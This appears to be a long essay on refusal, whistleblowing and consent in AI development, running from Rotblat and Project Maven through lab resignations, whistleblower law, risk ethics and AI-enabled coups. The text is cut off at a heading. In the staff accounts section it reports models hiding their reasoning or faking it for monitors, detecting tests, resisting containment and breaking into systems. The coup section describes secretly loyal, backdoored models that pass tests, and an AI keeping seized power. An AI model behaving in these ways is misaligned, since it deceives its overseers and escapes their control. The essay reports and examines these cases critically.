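Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos in 1944 to work on the American atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. He was unhappy about the work from the start. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their project long before, and he decided that his presence "was no longer justified", as *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds at that point.

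The American authorities nearly prevented Rotblat from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth, which holds an interview with him. *Rotblat* (2009) quotes his account that security officers had a thick file accusing him of spying and that his belongings disappeared on the train journey home.

Rotblat's departure didn't slow the project, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. He had to keep his reasons secret, so his leaving couldn't persuade his colleagues either. In a 1985 article, he recalled that many of them had stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and that some agreed with him but feared for their careers.

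Those who stayed and objected were no more successful at the time. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 other project scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels and didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Rotblat had more influence once he could speak. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and in 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. He had also known exactly what would make his work unjustified. Many AI researchers defend their work by pointing to a less careful rival, as Rotblat pointed to Germany, but few have said what they would need to learn about that rival to make them leave.

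### Google and Project Maven

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Around the same time, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military work. Bloomberg reported that managers postponed the feature. The engineers had no formal power to stop the project, but they had skills that Google couldn't quickly replace. An employee whose work is easier to reassign can't expect the same result.

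The protest changed what Google did for several years but didn't end Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other suppliers. Google removed its pledge about weapons in February 2025, and that July it won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million. It had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

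The limit that Google employees won in 2018 was a decision by managers, so later managers could reverse it. It might have lasted longer if Google had written it into its contracts or given an outside body a say in changing it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left that spring without signing. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

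Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox in May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days the company was releasing former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers they worried about were legal. They asked AI companies for four things:

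- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture that allows open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- no retaliation against employees who go public after other channels have failed

OpenAI gave way on the first point quickly, partly because releasing former employees from a promise doesn't delay a model. The fourth would have required companies to give up much more control, and none of the leading developers is publicly known to have accepted it in full.

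### Why Jacob Coxon left and Evan Hubinger stayed

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but felt they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

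Coxon thought this was a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (quoted by NDTV). He told Axios that models were becoming harder to monitor and now routinely detect when they are being tested. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected competition to make companies cut corners. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still has shares in OpenAI.

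Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Hubinger gave his fullest reasons for working at Anthropic in *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, from January 2023, when he moved there from a research institute. He wrote that he wanted to study dangerous behaviour close to the newest models. He conceded that Anthropic's work on more capable models did harm, for example by increasing competition between laboratories. But he was pessimistic about the future, and he thought a pessimist should be willing to take a risky bet, such as building advanced models to make them safer and to influence other companies.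 He called the strategy reasonable but said he was "quite uncertain".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic later, was similarly tentative. He wrote that working there might be the best way he could help, and that he wanted to find out by trying it.

Coxon and Hubinger agree on most of the facts but disagree about what to do, perhaps partly because their jobs differ. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by his own account it added directly to the danger. Hubinger looks for ways models go wrong. On Davis's theory, Coxon had the stronger reason to stop, even if Anthropic could replace him. Safety research can also add to the danger if it reassures customers and regulators about a model that is still unsafe.

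Hubinger also has a formal channel for objections, which Coxon's job didn't give him. He has led the Alignment Stress-Testing team, and one of its main tasks is to find places where Anthropic may be making a safety mistake. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he connects the team's work to the internal review required by the company's safety policy.

Thomson's warning about house doubters applies here. In *evhub's Shortform*, Hubinger invited outsiders to tell him what Anthropic should do differently. He said they could answer that it should shut down, but that he had heard this before and didn't find it very useful. One reader doubted that his team would challenge the beliefs that Anthropic's whole strategy depends on. Another thought that a workplace influences what people notice, even if they are honest and care about safety.

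Hubinger is willing to publicly contradict Anthropic's reassuring tone, which is some evidence that the company hasn't made him compliant. A list of decisions his team changed would be better evidence. An employee who stays in order to have influence can privately keep such a list and decide in advance how few changes would lead her to leave.

Both men could also be wrong about the danger. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits says that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security may be the more attainable place to start. If Dinaburg is right, a worried engineer might do more good by fixing test environments than by resigning.

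### What Coxon's resignation changed

Within five days, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) attributes this to the replies, in which several people who still worked at the laboratories confirmed what he had written. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). So Coxon's exit attracted attention partly because people who had stayed at the laboratories could back him up.

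Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon had written that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, but the call to slow frontier AI development that Amodei had just published ruled out a halt to training. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

That was a fair judgement in September, but by the end of November Anthropic had delayed a training run and paused the general release of new frontier models. Nobody outside the company can tell how much Coxon influenced these decisions. The July break-ins and the employees' joint statement that month were putting pressure on the company to take such steps before he left.

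### The staff accounts of November 2026

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to a reporter about them. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

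The employees disagreed about the remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect customers from a bad release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were already internal.

Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If so, raising concerns inside the companies was not working well, which would explain why so many people spoke to a journalist. Their number makes it unlikely that one disgruntled person invented the story. But the employees were anonymous, and Mills published no test results, so outsiders can't check how dangerous the models are. The accounts are good evidence that staff were alarmed, but weaker evidence that the models are dangerous.

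### Who has legal protection

An American employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including their refusal to do a lawful task. The main laws that could protect an employee at an AI company who raises a concern cover different people and subjects.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over them or power to investigate |
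| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | A suspected breach of the law | Public authorities, or people in the company with similar powers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | A breach of the AI Act or of many other EU laws | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public |
| US Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud, including fraud on shareholders | Federal authorities, Congress or a superior |

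SB 53 comes closest to meeting the demands in the right-to-warn letter, because it lets an employee report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month and inform their directors every quarter. But the law protects only staff whose job involves safety incidents. Hubinger's job would count, but Coxon, who trained models, might not have been protected. A contractor who tests models may also be unprotected.

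Section 1102.5 covers far more people and also protects an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal. It doesn't help if the dangerous act is lawful.

The EU's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It is the only one of the four that covers telling the public. An employee must normally report to an authority first, and may go public if she receives no adequate response, usually within three months. She may go public at once if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The Commission's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. It is less clear how much the EU protection could help an engineer whose employer dismisses her in San Francisco.

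The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Employees of a listed company can already rely on Sarbanes–Oxley if they reasonably believe the company has misled investors. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed on the stock market. If the company told investors that its models were under control and an employee had evidence that they weren't, her safety report could also count as a report of fraud.

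None of the American laws in the table protects a person for telling a journalist that a lawful project is dangerous, as the November sources did. A 2016 federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't cover disclosures to the press. American law also does little about pressures other than dismissal that keep people quiet. An employee due to receive a large block of shares next month has a reason to wait, and a foreign researcher on a common type of work visa has only 60 days after a job ends to find a new employer or leave the country.

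### Retaliation, and whether reports work

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than either the financial regulator or the auditors. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These are the employees' own accounts, and the study left out people who raised a problem quietly and solved it.

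There is no comparable study of AI companies, only disputed cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, sent OpenAI's board a memo in 2023 about what he considered poor protection against spies. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason, while OpenAI says raising the concern didn't lead to his dismissal.

Internal reports seem to do some good on average. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) examined nearly two million internal hotline reports from employees of more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. Well-run companies may attract more reports, so the reports may not explain all of the difference. Still, the finding is evidence against treating a large number of complaints as a sign of trouble.

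Most of those reports concerned familiar problems such as harassment and theft, which a manager can fix without giving up the company's main product. A company would have to give up much more to act on a warning that a frontier model is too dangerous to release. California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about SB 53 reports each year from 2027, which should at least show how many people use the law.

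Maya is in a better position than most, because testing for dangerous behaviour is her job and SB 53 covers her. She should send her warning in writing to the head of safety and through the anonymous channel. A warning sent through that channel may take up to three months to reach the directors, and the release is three weeks away, so she should also write to a director now and prepare a report to the attorney general. She should talk to a lawyer before copying any test logs, since taking the wrong files could give the company a lawful reason to dismiss her.

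She can also refuse to approve the test results. The company might find someone else to approve them, but a later inquiry could ask why it replaced the person who ran the tests. If the release goes ahead and she resigns, she should explain her reasons as fully as the law allows, so that her colleagues learn more from her departure than Rotblat's did from his.

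## Do the people exposed to the risk have a right to say no?

Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have never worked for an AI developer, so they cannot resign or refuse a task as a worried employee can, and no developer has asked for their consent. In 2016 Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, but no such board has appeared. He explained that if he were an outsider, he would wonder why OpenAI's founders "get to decide what happens to me". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the remark and objects that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever asked the public's permission.

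### Risk without consent

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Most people would say he wronged her by risking her life without asking, even though he didn't injure her.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes a similar complaint about AI developers. He imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström accepts that nobody can estimate the risk of a new AI model that precisely. But far more lives are at stake, and AI developers, unlike the driver, don't ask the people they put at risk.

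The usual objection to giving everyone a veto is that it would forbid almost everything. Every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian dies, and anyone who heats a house with coal slightly harms the neighbours' health. The philosopher Hansson (2004) writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if everyone exposed to such risks could refuse them, people would block one another in "a society of stalemates".

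One option is to ignore any risk below a certain limit, such as one in a million. But as Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974, a traditional theory of rights counts even the theft of a penny as a violation, so it has no basis for deciding how small a chance of death is too small to matter. Hansson therefore keeps the right not to be exposed to risk, but allows other considerations to override it.

The driving objection shows that the right can't be absolute, but it does little to justify the risk a developer imposes when its own staff think there is a serious chance of catastrophe. An American's chance of dying on the road is about 0.12% over ten years. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is over 80 times as large. His figure covers AI from every developer, though, so no single company imposes all of that risk.

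### A fair exchange of risks

Risk analysts commonly accept a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total expected harm. Hansson objects that this allows some people to be harmed so that others can gain. In his example, a chemical factory has a gas leak. Only one repairman is qualified to stop it, and he would have a 90% chance of dying if he went in. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so under a rule that compares totals, the repairman should be sent in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to the repairman.

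Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage and gives her a fair share of the benefits. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for you. Within such a system, you may live near a factory whose products you never use, while people elsewhere live near one that supplies you. The fair-share requirement rules out a society whose upper class leaves all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that is barely better off than it would be on its own.

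A developer that believed the 10% figure would struggle to meet this test. Human extinction would kill a farmer in Malawi as well as an engineer in San Francisco, but the farmer owns no shares in the company and exposes the engineer to no comparable danger in return. Very large benefits could make the arrangement good for him overall, but it wouldn't be fair unless he could count on receiving some of them, for example through a binding commitment to supply new medicines cheaply.

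### Justifying a risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* holds that an act is right if it can be justified to every person it affects. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and small complaints don't add up to outweigh a large one, so under this theory saving one woman's life takes priority over preventing any number of headaches.

This is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the philosopher Johann Frick's answer using one of his examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die.

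Scanlon originally judged policies by how people end up. On that view, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child left with a paralysed leg, so doctors should use the first vaccine. Frick considers each child's prospects beforehand. The second vaccine gives every child better prospects, and a doctor can truthfully tell each parent so. Scanlon later changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

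On Frick's view, a developer would have to show that its work is a good bet for each person. For a woman who can expect to live another 40 years, a 10% chance of dying soon shortens her life by four years on average. To make up for that, AI would have to give her about four and a half extra years if she survives. That is conceivable, since Dario Amodei has suggested that AI might double the human lifespan. But she may also care whether her children survive, and developers could build AI later. If waiting ten years cut the risk from 10% to 1%, waiting would probably be better for her.

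Slowing AI development might not be better for someone with a fatal cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a 30% chance of a cure if development continues at full speed and none if it slows. Her complaint against a delay would then be stronger than any healthy person's complaint against a 10% risk. Because contractualism doesn't add complaints together, her complaint could outweigh those of eight billion people, which is very hard to accept. Some philosophers let numbers count when the competing complaints are similar in strength, which would put the eight billion first. Still, a delay also needs to be justified to the people it would harm.

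Rüger has a different objection to Frick's view. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thicker glass. You must choose whether he shoots the person in the weaker box, who will die, or shoots at the other 25, who will survive with permanent disfigurement. If you can see who is in the weaker box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, shooting at the weaker box gives each hostage a 1 in 26 chance of dying, which on Rüger's figures is slightly better for each of them than likely disfigurement. On Frick's view, you would then let her die, and Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that right.

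This matters less for extinction, in which everyone dies, than for a smaller disaster. If a model helped someone create a disease that killed one person in a thousand, each victim would lose everything, however low the risk had looked beforehand.

### Permission by vote

People disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction in return for advanced AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

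Some philosophers try to settle such disagreements by asking what people would accept if they didn't know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average prospects. Rawls's rule would probably forbid a gamble on extinction, but Harsanyi's would allow it if the benefits were large enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this thought experiment helps with real risks.

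Häggström instead wants actual democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He saw nothing like this in August 2025. The American elections of November 2026 came closer, since worries about AI helped decide them, but nobody asked voters what chance of catastrophe they would accept.

A developer could answer that its work is legal and that elected governments have chosen not to stop it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has openly opposed slowing down because of competition with China. Pointing to elected governments is a better answer than relying on a company's own judgement that the risk is acceptable. But tolerating an industry isn't the same as approving a 10% risk of extinction, and an American president can't consent for the rest of the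 world. Authorisation would be more convincing from a legislature that had seen the developer's internal estimates, voted on a limit for the total risk and could withdraw its permission.

### If the estimate is wrong

Hubinger's figure may be far too high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, suspects, like some critics of the UN panel, that talk of rogue AI serves AI companies and distracts people from what those companies are doing now. If she is right, the public's main complaint should be about deception and present harm.

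Suppose the true risk were one in 10,000 over a decade. That is about a twelfth of an American's risk of dying on the road, so a fair exchange would be much easier to arrange and no individual would have a strong complaint. But because the risk falls on everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000. Häggström thinks such totals deserve serious weight, but he is reluctant to decide the question by them alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions.

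Developers aren't excused just because the risk is uncertain. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists judged it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know it couldn't have, but the people in charge went ahead without knowing that. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Hansson adds that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be a large part of the danger. A company whose own specialists give an alarming estimate should therefore produce evidence against that estimate or slow down until it can.

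### What the public says

In September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, roughly a quarter thought it was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities in both parties thought it was too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). When asked which party they trusted to do a better job on AI, 39% of respondents said neither.

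*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed that month opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The survey defined this as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that in October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. They most trusted independent experts, outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI.

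It is less clear whether Americans want a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. A week earlier, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. The results may conflict less than they seem, because a pause is temporary and a ban on superintelligence would not affect most AI. Support for a bill also depends on how the pollster describes it.

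The polls are good evidence against any claim that the American public has silently agreed to the AI race. But people who want a slower pace may not be willing to give up AI's benefits to get it, and Navigator found that AI still ranked below inflation and the economy.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed the statement, as did tens of thousands of others.

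Under the second condition, developers would need the public's support before going ahead with a superintelligence, even one that experts considered safe. At present, they can go ahead unless the public finds a way to stop them. However, the statement isn't binding on anyone, and it doesn't define strong support or explain whether a poll would be enough and which countries would count.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to enforce a ban, and admits that it would have serious drawbacks. The world would lose some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and the powers needed to enforce the treaty could help authoritarian governments. People asked to approve superintelligence should hear about these drawbacks of a ban as well as the danger of building it.

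### Refusing an automated decision

Nobody can yet veto frontier AI on the public's behalf, though some non-profits have asked a California court to halt it. People do have narrower ways to refuse. Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan.

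Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human review the decision and can contest it.

Courts have stopped companies from avoiding the rule by adding a token human reviewer. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber had dismissed some drivers by largely automated means, with little more than symbolic involvement by its staff. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

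The right can therefore undo a particular dismissal or refusal. It can't stop Uber from using the program on other drivers, or a developer from training the model behind it. It also gives little protection to someone whose doctor seriously considers an AI's advice and then follows it, because a human made that decision.

### Bargaining over AI at work

Workers can win broader limits by bargaining together. Hollywood screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract that prevented studios from making them use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a contract that bars fully automated port equipment until 2030.

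These agreements bind only the employers who sign them, and only until they expire. The screenwriters' contract didn't stop AI companies from training models on scripts. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. The law requires employers to bargain with unions over pay, hours and working conditions, but usually not over which products to make. A union at an AI company could demand talks about workloads or dismissals, but probably couldn't force the company to negotiate over whether to train a dangerous model.

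In Germany, an employer needs the consent of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. But in 2024 a Hamburg court refused to let a council block ChatGPT at one company, because employees used it through private accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did there.

### Blocking a data centre

Residents can sometimes keep AI infrastructure out of their town, because a data centre needs land, power and planning permission. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $18 billion of American projects that local opposition helped block and $46 billion that it helped delay between May 2024 and March 2025.

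In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre that would have used the city's water. The refusal protected Tucson's water supply, but the developer redesigned the cooling system to need much less water and continued the project outside the city limits.

Most residents object to a data center's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, and a company can often meet those objections without changing its models. If enough towns refused data centers, a shortage of computing power could slow the whole industry. But a town council can't set conditions on how a company tests a model, and the company may train it elsewhere.

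### Asking a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear from experts and then make recommendations. In 2024, a 60-person assembly in Belgium spent three weekends discussing AI. An assembly could consider questions the polls leave out, such as what level of risk would be tolerable and which benefits might justify it. Its members would also be closer than poll respondents to the informed public that Häggström wants.

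A citizens' assembly can't stop anything unless somebody with power acts on its advice. In Ireland, one recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed the ban in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. A government could promise, before an assembly on AI meets, to hold a parliamentary vote on its recommendations by a fixed date. Developers could also promise to pause a training run until that vote, though they would have to trust the government to keep to the date.

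### Countries with no say

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and can't vote for the politicians who regulate most of the leading developers. Some of their governments can refuse the products, as Italy did in 2023 when its data protection authority made OpenAI block ChatGPT there for about a month. But a ban like that wouldn't protect Italians from an agent that escaped during a test in California.

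Rost calls it *non-domination* when nobody can interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. It requires that the people affected have a practical way to challenge and override decisions. Rost compared six governance arrangements and found that non-domination and public justification were under strain more consistently than the ability to correct AI systems. Rost acknowledges that one person made all the ratings, but the ratings fit the position of someone in Kenya or Peru, who can't vote in American elections and has no seat on a developer's board.

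Communities abroad can sometimes refuse AI infrastructure. In 2024 a Chilean court partly reversed the permit for a Google data centre in Santiago because of its possible effect on the water supply, and Google later agreed to redesign it. A few countries have more influence. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, so either the Dutch or the Taiwanese government could slow frontier AI in every country that depends on the chips.

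Most governments have no such advantage and would have to act together. They could ask for a guaranteed share of the benefits and for voting seats on an international body that approved the largest training runs. The United States and China would have to agree to both, and so far neither has offered other countries a vote on how much risk its developers may take.

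## What happens to refusal when AI does the work?

People who have no vote on what a government or company does have sometimes been protected by its need for others to carry out its orders. A ruler can't arrest a thousand opponents alone. He needs clerks to find their addresses, police officers to make the arrests and drivers to move the prisoners, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do this work, he would no longer need the clerks, officers and drivers to agree.

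### Soldiers and officials who refused

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders didn't carry out orders to drag lawmakers out of the building, and a senior intelligence official refused to help track down politicians on an arrest list. Within about two and a half hours, 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber and voted against the decree. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

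People without weapons can refuse too. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Civil servants ignored the new government's instructions, a general strike shut down the city, and the putsch collapsed in four days.

But people often obey. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men they were about to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, and that the older men could step out if they didn't feel up to it. According to Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992), only about a dozen of some 500 men stepped out at first. The battalion killed about 1,500 people.

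Refusal works best when a few people are enough to spoil the plan. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is 82%. Real people influence one another, so a thousand frightened officials may all keep quiet, but plotters are still safer when they need fewer people. AI could therefore weaken this check even if it replaced only some of the people a plot needs.

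### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute, made the fullest case for this worry in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They argue that once AI surpasses people at most tasks, a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

- *Singular loyalty*: a head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
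- *Secret loyalty*: the head of an AI project trains a model to serve him while appearing to serve its users. The model passes the army's tests, and the army installs it. If AI systems help to train their successors, the loyalty could spread to later models.
- *Exclusive access*: a few people in a company or government have AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

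The interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) opens with the question of how people stage a coup without AI. Much of an ordinary coup is persuasion. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore rush to a radio station and announce that they have already won. Plotters wouldn't have to persuade AI systems that were loyal to them from the start.

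Unlike a thousand clerks, a thousand copies of a model have all had the same training, so if one accepts an order, most of the others probably will too. If a copy refuses, a plotter can delete the conversation, reword the order and try again. A clerk who refuses remembers the order and may later describe it in court, as several South Korean officers did.

### Weak points in the argument

No one has staged an AI-enabled coup, and the case for expecting one rests on reasoning about machines that don't yet exist. A coup requires someone to occupy buildings and guard prisoners, and replacing soldiers entirely would take large numbers of capable robots. This objection is weaker if the plotters use AI for surveillance, planning and paperwork and rely on a small loyal force for the rest.

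People would also have to hand over control first. Generals and legislators have good reason not to let one person command an army of machines, since they would lose their power. They could refuse then, but each step might seem harmless. A ministry that automates its payroll, then its records and then its police dispatch may never make a decision that anyone thinks worth opposing.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter has to trust the AI to give him power after it takes over a country. If it did, that would suggest its makers had aligned it fairly well. A poorly aligned AI might keep the power for itself, because the plotter would have few people left to control it. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it doesn't reassure anyone else, since a reckless one could still cause a takeover that neither he nor the public wanted.

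The plotter's advantage also shrinks if courts, legislators and rival companies have similar AI. Davidson and his co-authors accept this, and recommend that developers share access to their best systems and governments buy AI for critical uses from several suppliers. The argument is most convincing as the modest claim that AI will probably reduce the number of willing people a large wrong requires well before one person could commit it alone.

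### What people ask a machine to do

Everyday dishonesty is easier to study than coups. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people ask machines to do for them and whether the machines do it.

In the first study, 597 participants each saw ten private die rolls. For each roll, they earned the reported number in cents. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how those participants instructed it.

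| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those who were offered a machine used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

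The researchers' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can't avoid seeing what she is doing, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell among people who had to write out every rule, which the researchers hadn't expected. Merely handing over the act seems to make dishonesty easier.

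Companies commonly give AI agents goals instead of detailed rules, so the result for the dial is worrying. A sales director who tells an agent to raise revenue may never ask for a misleading advertisement, but she has good reason to expect one, and being vague doesn't free her from blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Nuremberg principle that acting on orders doesn't remove responsibility, and apply it to people who follow an AI system's instructions. It would be odd to hold those people responsible but excuse the director who set the goal.

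### Who carries out a dishonest order

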